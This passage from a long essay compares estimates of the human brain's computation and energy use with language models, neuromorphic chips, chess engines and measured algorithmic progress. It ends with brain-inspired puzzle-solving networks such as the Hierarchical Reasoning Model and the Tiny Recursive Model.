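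Learning probably adds little. Several of the experts thought it would roughly double the total computation, as calculating corrections by backpropagation does in an artificial network. Some of the brain's changes are also very slow. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps that carry most synapses, appear or disappear in two weeks.

Estimates of the brain's computation based on models of neurons could be wrong if real neurons do much more than those models include. Researchers have trained artificial networks to predict the behaviour of single neurons, and some of these networks use between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron. If every neuron needed that much, the brain's total would be between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP/s. But another program might imitate a neuron equally well with less computation.

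It is hard to find out which details matter, because neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated this problem by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and manipulate every part of it, yet the methods did not reveal how it processed information.

### Scaling up from the retina

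The functional method avoids this problem by starting with a task that people understand. The best-known example is Moravec's estimate, which takes the billion instructions per second needed to match the retina and multiplies it by how many times larger the brain is, giving 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's estimate can change by a factor of 100 depending on whether he scales up from the retina by the brain's size or by its number of neurons. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that in the 1980s he used the number of neurons and got 10¹³. With the neuron counts in his 1998 book, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, the same method gives only 10¹².

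Moravec's starting figure is uncertain too. His programs detect edges and movements, but the retina may do more. Some recent networks that predict the signals leaving the retina use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s for each output cell. The retina has about a million of these cells, so matching it this way would take at least 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

The rest of the brain may also differ from the retina, where signals flow almost entirely in one direction. Moravec's *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) defended the comparison by arguing that neurons throughout the brain seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. Carlsmith gives this method less weight than counting spikes, though he thinks estimates from the visual cortex are weak evidence that his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ isn't far too low.

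### Ceilings from physics and communication

The limit method applies Landauer's limit to the brain's power supply. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Anders Sandberg that a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 10²² bits per second. This ceiling applies to the brain but doesn't strictly limit how much computation a computer would need, since a computer might take many FLOP to reproduce one physical event in a neuron. Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be above the ceiling.

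For the communication method, the research group AI Impacts estimated that signals cross connections in the brain between about 2 × 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹⁴ times a second. The few supercomputers it examined performed roughly 600 FLOP for every connection crossed in a standard test. If brains have a similar ratio, they perform the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers chose that ratio to suit supercomputers, and there is no clear reason for evolution to have arrived at the same one. Carlsmith did not check this method in detail.

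He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%. These probabilities are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates. At the time, a $10,000 graphics chip could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷.

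### Dettmers's much higher estimate

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's central figure. He called this a lower bound and argued that machines were unlikely to surpass human intelligence this century.

Dettmers thinks older estimates treat neurons as far too simple. A neuron receives most of its signals through branching fibres called dendrites. Biologists have found that dendrites can produce their own spikes, which amplify signals in neighbouring branches before anything reaches the cell body. Dettmers compares a single neuron to a small two-layer image-recognition network.

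He multiplies 86 billion neurons by 200 updates a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and 250 dendritic branches per neuron. He then multiplies by 25, because he lets each of a synapse's five recent states interact with each of a branch's five recent states.

Dettmers's estimate counts a calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,250 steps per neuron instead of 2.5 million. It could also keep a running total that fades with time instead of revisiting the last five moments at every update. With these two changes, Dettmers's own figures give about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

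Even that may be too high. Dettmers assumes that the average neuron fires about 200 times a second, far more than Lennie's energy calculation allows. At a realistic firing rate, most synapses would have nothing new to calculate in most updates.

Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound because it leaves out learning, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the proteins and genes that adjust how neurons behave. These may all matter, but many act over seconds, minutes or longer, so even a complicated calculation might add little to the total if the program rarely had to repeat it. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but not conclusive, since a slow change can depend on something the program must track continuously.

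Dettmers also considers it "rather arrogant" to claim that people could achieve the same with less computation when they don't understand how the brain learns. This is a fair reason to distrust confident low estimates, but not knowing the brain's algorithm isn't evidence that it needs a lot of computation. He also calculates the computation needed to imitate neurons, and performing the same function another way may take much less.

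### Simulating a machine and doing its job

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses a pocket calculator to illustrate the difference between doing a calculation and simulating hardware that does it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few processor cycles. It can also get the same answer by simulating the calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, but that takes far more computation because it has to track thousands of transistors and wires as they change.

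The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, is a real example. Its processor generally ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, some emulators, which are programs that let a computer play the console's games, ran well on 25-megahertz computers. They were imperfect copies, and some games needed special corrections, but people could still enjoy playing them. One programmer later tried to reproduce the console exactly, and in 2011 he was struggling to make his emulator run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer. His emulator needed a processor running about 120 times as fast as the earlier ones needed, and about 1,000 times as fast as the console's.

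Simulating every transistor takes even more computation. A program called DICE does this for very old arcade games. According to the 2011 article that Byrnes cites, the fastest computers available could not run even *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game from 1972, at full speed this way.

The same thing could happen with brains. A group of neurons may need elaborate chemistry to produce a steady rhythm that a programmer can produce with a sine function. Moravec imagined a compiler (a program that translates other programs) that could turn a neuron-by-neuron simulation into efficient code with the same behaviour. He pointed out that such a compiler would have to solve the problem of artificial intelligence by itself.

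These examples show that simulation can be very wasteful, but not how wasteful it would be for a brain. Programmers know exactly what a calculator and a console are supposed to do, so they can tell which details to leave out, but nobody can do that yet for most of the brain.

### Byrnes's ceiling and the memory problem

Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a conservative upper bound. He starts with Carlsmith's calculation but prefers the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ synapses, because the higher one seems to rest on an unexplained number in a talk and on repeated rounding up. He accepts one FLOP per spike. He finds it plausible that dendrites do little more than simple logical operations such as AND and OR, which could each take much less than one FLOP.

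These choices give at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a program that still imitates neurons. Byrnes expects programmers who understood the brain's algorithm to reduce this by perhaps another factor of 100 if they wrote it directly for a computer, though he admits he doesn't justify that number.

His upper limit is close to the speed of a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a gaming computer with one of these cards could run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as von Neumann. He meant an AI that researchers had already spent about three years improving, not the first working version.

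The card also needs enough memory. Byrnes based his original limit of 10 gigabytes of learned information on two guesses. The first was that the language model GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as much knowledge of things like grammar and celebrities as any person, which implies that a person holds at most about one gigabyte of it. The second was that this kind of knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex, which gives a limit of about ten gigabytes for the whole cortex.

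In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books would take up about three gigabytes when compressed, but Peek also memorised telephone directories, which are much harder to compress.

The correction did not change Byrnes's forecast, but it makes the hardware question harder. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of its own memory, so 100 gigabytes would fill more than four cards. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second but 100 gigabytes only ten times. Byrnes replies that people use very little of their memory at any moment. Someone looking at a painting may not notice that it resembles a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. If the brain searched all its memories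 several times a second, nobody would need such reminders.

One commenter objected to what Byrnes counted, arguing that a network may need far more connections than the information in it would suggest, because a compact network has to do more calculation to use what it stores. The commenter added that graphics cards reach full speed only on dense grids of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse, like a grid that is mostly zeros. The commenter estimated that running one brain-sized network would take about 100 cards, because one card could not read the connection strengths fast enough.

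Byrnes doubts that the brain's wasteful storage reduces its calculations by much. He roughly estimates that GPT-3 uses a tenth of the computation that the brain's language areas use for a similar amount of thinking. This assumes the two do equally useful work, which is disputed. The argument that a single gaming card is enough is therefore much weaker for memory than for arithmetic.

### When the brain's figure is an upper bound

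If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to reproduce everything a brain does, the most efficient possible program that thinks as well and as fast as a person needs no more than that. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the computation required, provided the estimate includes every process that matters and the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough.

Until developers know the brain's algorithm or one at least as efficient, they may need more computation than this estimate. The estimate therefore does not predict how much the first human-level systems will use, because their developers may use extra computation to make up for a principle they have not discovered. Byrnes considers this the most likely way for his forecast to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

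The first systems could also use more computation than necessary because they copy too much biological detail. Carlsmith cites an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation, where most participants thought an emulation would need enough detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If such an emulation came first, it might use at least 1,000 times as much computation as his central figure, even if that figure is right.

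The brain's figure is not a minimum either. However, Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain's methods to be close to the best possible for at least some tasks that use most of its resources. The brain's figure would be close to a lower bound for those tasks, but Carlsmith did not investigate whether such tasks exist.

### A language model's running compute

Mistral Large 4, a language model from October 2026, uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵.

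The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate for the brain. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the model and the brain use the same amount of computation, and at the high end the brain uses 10,000 times more. People also speak two or three words a second, far fewer than the model's 100 tokens, though they see, move and think about other things at the same time.

The comparison also leaves out memory. A computer that runs the model must store all its parameters, including those it does not use for the current token. If each parameter takes one byte, the computer must read 49 gigabytes for every token, or 4,900 gigabytes per second to produce 100 tokens per second for one user. An RTX 4090 can perform eight times as many FLOP/s as the model needs, but it can read data at only about a fifth of the necessary speed. Developers reduce this problem by answering many users at once.

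Long reasoning requires more computation. A model may generate thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and it has to compare each new token with the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. At 100 tokens a second, it would produce 360,000 tokens in an hour and use about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, not counting these comparisons. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it would use the same amount in about 35 seconds. But systems that explore several solutions in parallel can multiply the computation many times.

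Most importantly, the comparison leaves out the quality of the work. A model that uses a hundredth of the brain's computation is not 100 times more efficient if it cannot finish the task, or if a person has to spend an hour correcting its work. A fair comparison would measure the computation used per task finished to the same standard. By that measure, the model may be far more efficient than people at translating a letter but far less efficient at a job it keeps getting wrong.

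### Energy

A 20-watt brain uses 10 watt-hours in half an hour. In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for cooling and idle machines. The brain therefore uses as much energy in half an hour as about 40 such prompts. If a person takes half an hour to write something that a model can write in response to one such prompt, the person's brain alone uses far more energy than the model.

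Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, can reverse this result. If an agent called its model 200 times and each call used as much energy as Google's median prompt, the task would take 48 watt-hours, which is what a brain uses in almost two and a half hours. Many calls would probably use more, because an agent often processes long documents or large amounts of code. The agent would still use less energy than a person's brain if the same task took the person a whole day.

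The brain's energy use per operation depends on which estimate of its computation is right. The V100, a graphics chip from 2017, uses about 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is 150 times more efficient than the V100. If it does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the two are about equally efficient.

Even a very inefficient machine could be cheap to run. Byrnes calculated that one using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, much less than the minimum wage where he lives.

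### What neuromorphic chips have achieved

Besides combining memory and processing, some neuromorphic chips imitate spikes, so that a circuit does work only when a signal arrives.

IBM's NorthPole chip keeps all its memory next to its processing circuits, though it does not use spikes. In 2023 IBM researchers reported that, on a standard image-recognition network, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip with transistors of similar size. The following year they ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole chips, which together drew 672 watts. The system produced about 70 times as many tokens per joule as the graphics chip that responded fastest in their tests. This comparison favours NorthPole, because graphics chips waste a lot of energy when they respond as quickly as possible instead of serving many users together.

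Intel's Loihi 2 chips use spikes. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of them in Hala Point, a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. At the same power per neuron, a system with as many neurons as the human brain would draw almost 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as the brain. Intel says Hala Point can run its neurons 20 times faster than a brain does. If so, the larger system would use about 500 times as much energy as the brain for the same amount of activity. But Hala Point's neurons are much simpler than real ones.

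In 2025 researchers reported that a 370-million-parameter language model they had redesigned for Loihi 2 used about half as much energy as a comparable model on a small graphics chip. The models in these tests are tiny compared with the largest ones, which developers still run on graphics chips and similar processors. Scaling up is also expensive, because memory next to the processing circuits takes up a lot of space on a chip. At the number of parameters per chip in IBM's test, the active parameters of Mistral Large 4 alone would fill about 260 NorthPole chips.

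## How much a better algorithm can save

A better algorithm makes many operations unnecessary, whereas specialised chips reduce the time and energy each operation takes. It can also run on computers people already own. If people keep buying computers but run poor algorithms on them, they create a *computing overhang*, meaning that existing hardware could do far more with better algorithms that nobody has found yet.

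Suppose a company owns a million chips and its best program needs 1,000 of them to do one engineer's work, so the company can run 1,000 copies. If a researcher then finds an algorithm that does the same work with a hundredth of the computation, the company can run 100,000 copies as soon as it installs the new software. To run that many copies of the old program, it would need another 99 million chips. If the company keeps adding chips, a later discovery would increase the number of copies by even more.

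An overhang could exist even if the brain's algorithms were the best possible. A single data-centre chip can now perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. If that figure is right and the chip has enough memory, an algorithm as efficient as the brain's would let it do one person's thinking.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that it is already too late to gain much safety by discovering the algorithm early. Some people think an early discovery would be safer because less hardware would be ready to run it, but Byrnes notes that people had apparently bought 130,000 RTX 4090 cards by early 2023. His argument depends on his forecast that one such card will be enough to run the algorithm.

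### How chess programs save work

Chess provides some of the best measurements of what better algorithms can save, because the Elo system rates players by their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 76% of the points.

A traditional chess program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers and so on, then scores the positions it reaches. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead leads to 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. *Alpha-beta pruning* avoids most of this work. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it skips the other replies to that move. If it always tried the best moves first, it would need to score only about 54,000 positions to reach the same decision. Real programs have to guess which moves are best, so they save less.

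Other shortcuts carry some risk of missing a good move. In *null-move pruning*, the program gives its opponent a free turn in the search. If the program's position is still very strong, it stops analysing, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu left this method out of IBM's chess computer because early research had not convinced them it was worth using (*Deep Blue*, 2001). They relied on 480 special-purpose chips, which examined an average of 126 million positions per second during long searches in the 1997 match against Kasparov. APS News' *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2002) estimates that Kasparov examined about three positions per second.

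Stockfish, a free chess program, uses both kinds of pruning (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues built, uses a neural network to search more selectively, as AlphaGo does. They report in *AlphaZero* (2018) that their program examined only a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish and still beat it easily in a match.

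Stockfish later adopted a small neural network. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that on one test computer, Stockfish 8 examined 7.5 million positions per second, while Stockfish 12, which has the network, examined only 4.6 million. But Stockfish 12 was better at judging positions that Stockfish 8 had misjudged against AlphaZero. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) ranks Stockfish 17 as the strongest engine of its time. The rating for Stockfish 14 below comes from *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, and Kasparov's comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*.

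| Player | Positions per second | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | About 3 (APS News) | Rated 2851 (AI Impacts) |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million (Campbell and colleagues) | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| Stockfish 8, on 44 processor cores | 60 million (Silver and colleagues) | Lost to AlphaZero |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 60,000 (Silver and colleagues) | Won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 against Stockfish 8 |
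| Stockfish 14, 2021 | 9.2 million (*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*) | Rated 3745 among computers |

Computer ratings come mostly from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ones.

Examining fewer positions does not necessarily take less computation. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. The network is convolutional, so it uses most of them once for each of the board's 64 squares, which takes roughly 3.5 billion FLOP per position. At 60,000 positions per second, AlphaZero needed about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for the human brain. Stockfish's 44 processor cores performed perhaps 10¹¹ to 10¹² instructions per second. AlphaZero's search is more like a person's, but it used hundreds of times more computation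 than Stockfish's.

### Kasparov's level on an old home computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong user estimated in 2020 how early an ordinary home computer could have beaten Kasparov if it had run modern software. The user imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine, then had the limited versions play each other to estimate their ratings. Stockfish seemed to reach Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz 486, a home-computer chip from 1994, whereas Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer when it beat him in 1997.

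The same user repeated the experiment in 2021 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The first version had relied on general speed ratings for old processors. The new one used measurements of how fast Stockfish actually ran on them, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. The chess programs of the period reached Kasparov's level on home computers only around 2006, so better software was worth about nine years of hardware progress. In the first version, the user had estimated the saving at two to three orders of magnitude.

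The savings compared with Deep Blue were much larger, at least in the number of positions examined. In the 2021 results, Stockfish needed to examine between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move to match Kasparov's rating. Deep Blue would have examined about 23 billion in a three-minute search, more than 100,000 times as many. The difference in computation was smaller, because Deep Blue's special circuits could evaluate a position with very little computation.

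Even a computer from before 1997 may have been fast enough. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 positions per second with Stockfish, so it would need 22 seconds to examine 137,000, and players in a championship match have several minutes per move. But the user warns that the dates before 2000 are uncertain and that computers of that time had little memory. The ratings are also estimates from games between copies of one program, and nobody tested the handicapped versions against grandmasters.

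Stockfish gained less and less from additional computing power. At 17 million positions per move, halving the number lowered its rating by only 14 points, but at 8,500 positions, halving it lowered the rating by 335. An algorithm can save a lot of computation in the range where halving it barely lowers the rating, but no algorithm can do much on a very slow machine. The user guessed that future chess programs would never reduce computation by more than a factor of 1,000 compared with the old ones.

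Better hardware might also have let a desktop computer beat the world champion. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, estimated that a redesigned chip could examine 30 million positions per second, which might be enough. The Stockfish experiment suggests that the computer didn't need a special chip.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a transformer could play chess well without looking ahead. They took positions from ten million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the trained model rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one.

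Ruoss and colleagues' largest model, with 270 million parameters, was rated 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Hardly any of the puzzles appeared in its training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers. But against other programs it was rated only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. They conclude that the model learned a good approximation of Stockfish's search but could not fully replace it.

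The transformer saves no computation either. Each move it rates takes 79 tokens to describe, so choosing among 30 moves takes about 10¹² FLOP. Stockfish made the same choice in 1.5 seconds on one processor, using something like 10¹⁰ instructions. The transformer therefore does about 100 times as much arithmetic and plays worse. Its training also depended on Stockfish's searches. But it has only 16 layers, so it needs few steps in a row, and a large parallel machine with slow parts can still run it quickly. A method like this suits a brain much better than Stockfish's long sequence of small calculations.

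A small amount of search can make a chess program much stronger. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, was rated 2292 in a tournament run by researchers when it played the move its network ranked highest. When it could explore 400 continuations before each move, its rating rose to 2858. DeepMind says that grandmasters examine hundreds of moves per decision, so this version of Leela searched about as much as a person. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, BT4, plays at grandmaster level without any search. BT4 also won all five games against a person rated above 2100, but grandmasters usually have ratings of at least 2500.

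### Smaller than an insect's brain

We can use these results to check Christiano's remark that a brain much smaller than an insect's could play chess much better than any human. Byrnes checked it by counting connections, but we can also compare computation. Under Carlsmith's assumptions about how often synapses receive spikes and how many FLOP each spike takes, a honey bee's billion synapses do the equivalent of 10⁸ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s, though insect neurons may behave differently from ours.

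Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 3302 on one 2.4-gigahertz processor core, which performs a few billion instructions per second. Someone with Kasparov's rating could expect to win only about 7% of the points against it. Christiano's remark is therefore plausible for Stockfish, but not for AlphaZero, which at its match speed takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as a bee's brain.

Stockfish needed only something like a 1995 home computer to match Kasparov. Such a computer ran at about a millionth of the speed Moravec estimated for the brain, so Yudkowsky's guess about it is roughly right if we consider only chess.

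It is much harder to say how much of this saving would carry over to other kinds of thinking. Chess has exact rules, and developers can test every idea quickly and reliably. After changing Stockfish, its developers run thousands of fast games to see whether it wins more often. A biologist choosing an experiment may wait years to find out whether the choice was good. With so little feedback, people would probably find better ways of doing biology much more slowly.

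### How fast machine learning has improved

Outside chess, researchers usually measure how much less computation it takes to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition, using AlexNet, a network from 2012, as their standard. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained six well-known networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. The most efficient, from 2019, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved by a factor of only 11 over the same period.

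Hernandez and Brown also cite an earlier review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and several kinds of mathematical problem. Grace found that gains from better algorithms ranged from half the size of gains from better hardware to about the same size. She warned that these figures were probably optimistic, because researchers tend to measure the problems where they are making fast progress.

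Progress on language models seems to have been faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed more than 200 models and estimated that better methods had reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three per year, or about 20,000 over nine years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more direct test, finding newer models that match an older one with less training compute. The estimated yearly reductions range from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The researchers consider this method quite unreliable because they have so little data.

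#### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the performance level researchers choose as the standard. If the standard is easy, an old method can reach it with a little more computation, so a new method seems to save little. If it is very hard, the old method might need an enormous amount of computation or never get there. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculate that this choice could change the measured rate of progress by a factor of about ten. Cotra's forecast relied on the AlexNet result, an easy standard, and therefore assumed too low a rate of algorithmic improvement.

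Matching an earlier model is also easier than being the first to reach its level. Later developers know the result is possible, can use any methods the first developers published, and may be able to train on the first model's answers. The yearly savings can therefore be very large for companies catching up and much smaller for those at the frontier.

Better data can also look like a better algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dataset whose creators claimed it made training ten times more efficient. A model trained on it would need less computation even if its learning method had not changed.

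### Savings that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 20,000-fold saving in computation. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together saved only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold saving at this scale.

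They trained networks of different sizes and found a likely explanation for much of the rest. The transformer's advantage over an older network, the LSTM, increased with the amount of training. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy standard, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Suppose a network's avoidable error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) with the transformer and *C*^(−*b*) with the LSTM, where *C* is the training compute and *a* is larger than *b*. The LSTM then needs compute proportional to *C*^(*a*/*b*) to match a transformer trained with compute *C*. The saving is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it grows as *C*^(*a*/*b* − 1). If *a* is 25% larger than *b*, for example, the saving grows tenfold whenever the transformer's training compute grows 10,000-fold.

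Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to about 10²² FLOP, following the general trend among notable models up to 2023, and estimated that the total saving was a factor of 3,360. They attribute a factor of 352 to the change from LSTMs to early transformers, and another 3.7 to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP gained a factor of only about 20, less than the 32 that ten years of Moore's law would provide.

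These figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so a small error in either exponent would change the result considerably. Someone might also find better settings for LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less at large scale. Still, the experiments show that a single yearly rate can be misleading, because it depends on the baseline. The same researchers estimate that a series of growing transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, over which the saving stays at a factor of two.

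This also affects who would benefit from a computing overhang. If a new algorithm cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1,000 only in enormous training runs, the companies with the largest data centres will gain the most. A university group with a few chips might gain very little, or might test the algorithm and wrongly conclude that it is no better than the old one.

### Engineers' waste and the brain's

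Researchers measured these savings by comparing artificial networks with earlier artificial networks. Suppose a language model in 2012 needed a billion times as much computation to learn something as the best possible imitation of the brain would. After a 20,000-fold improvement, it would still need 50,000 times as much. If the two had been equally efficient in 2012, the model would now be 20,000 times more efficient than the imitation. The researchers would have measured the same trend in both cases.

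The trends therefore show that engineers' earlier methods were very wasteful. They don't show how much waste remains in engineers' current methods, or how wasteful the brain's methods are. Measuring the brain's waste requires a direct comparison on the same task, as in chess.

The experiments on scale offer one reason why better algorithms might exist unnoticed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods could perform worse than current ones in small tests but better in large ones. Evolution could try methods only at the size of an animal's brain, and most researchers can try theirs only on small networks. Finding an algorithm that uses much less computation than the brain might therefore take a great deal of computation.

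## Whether successful AI systems resemble the brain

If the brain's design is close to the best possible, engineers who care only about performance should end up with something similar, as Cannell predicts. If it is only one good design among many, the best systems could work quite differently. Researchers can test this by adding a brain-like feature to a network to see whether it performs better, or by comparing the activity, methods or mistakes of a network that already performs well with those of people.

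### A puzzle solver modelled on the brain

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a brain-inspired network with 27 million parameters, while large language models have billions. The researchers tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The network scored 40.3%, while OpenAI's language model o3-mini scored 34.5% at its high setting.

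Wang and colleagues took three ideas from neuroscience. The brain's areas form a hierarchy, the higher areas work more slowly than the lower ones, and signals travel backward as well as forward, which lets the brain refine its first impressions. Their network has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's result, and the fast module starts again from there. Wang and colleagues interpret the slow module as planning and the fast one as handling the details. An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, each time starting from the state the network has reached, so that the network can improve its answer.

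Wang and colleagues also compared the trained network with the mouse cortex, measuring how many independent ways the activity in each part can vary. The slow module scored about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 3. In mice, the ratio between higher and lower cortical areas is about 2.25. The two modules had almost equal scores before training, so the difference came from training. The researchers concede that this is only a correlation and that they have not shown the difference helps the network solve puzzles.

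ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then tested the network. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the network scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, which is impressive for its size. The foundation also changed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size replaces the two modules | Score comes within about 5 points of the original |
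| The outer loop allows one refinement instead of none | Score rises by 13 points |
| The outer loop runs eight times instead of once | Score doubles |
| The network trains only on the test puzzles' own examples | Score falls from 41% to 31% |

The fast and slow modules, the most distinctively brain-like part of the design, therefore contributed little. Part of the five-point difference may even come from the two modules doing more computation than the transformer. The outer loop mattered much more, mainly during training. Networks trained with it scored over 15 points higher even when they had to answer in a single pass.

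The network doesn't solve these puzzles as a person would, either. Its developers trained it on the test puzzles' examples, though not the answers, along with rotated, reflected and recoloured copies. When the network answers, it receives only a grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, so it must already have stored the rule in its parameters. It cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it has never seen, whereas a person can work out the rule of a new puzzle from its examples.

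A few months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological reasoning. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. She reinterpreted the slow module's state as the current answer and the fast module's state as notes on how to improve it. The network revises the notes several times, then revises the answer, and repeats. The model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the paper won first place in the competition's paper awards. The model still depends on the puzzle codes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that its accuracy falls to zero if it receives a blank or random code.

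Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested changes to her tiny model on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The unchanged model solved 87.4% of them. Going back to two separate networks reduced this to 82.4%, and splitting the notes into six parts reduced it to 77.6%. Restoring a training shortcut used by Wang and colleagues reduced it the most, to 56.5%, about the same as the original network's 55%. Wang and colleagues had traced each error back through only the last step of each module, partly because the brain probably can't trace errors through a long series of past states. Tracing errors through a full round of revisions worked far better, although it is less like the brain and takes more memory.

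Neuroscience still deserves some credit, because loops were one of the three ideas that Wang and colleagues took from it. But engineers already had a similar design, the Universal Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Jolicoeur-Martineau does not know why loops help so much, but she suspects that a small network run many times is less likely than a large one to memorise its few training examples.

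These results concern small networks and grid puzzles, so they can't show that brain-like structure never helps. They do show how easily people can credit it with results that have another cause. Brain-like structure also wasn't necessary for a high score, since the general-purpose language model Grok 4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

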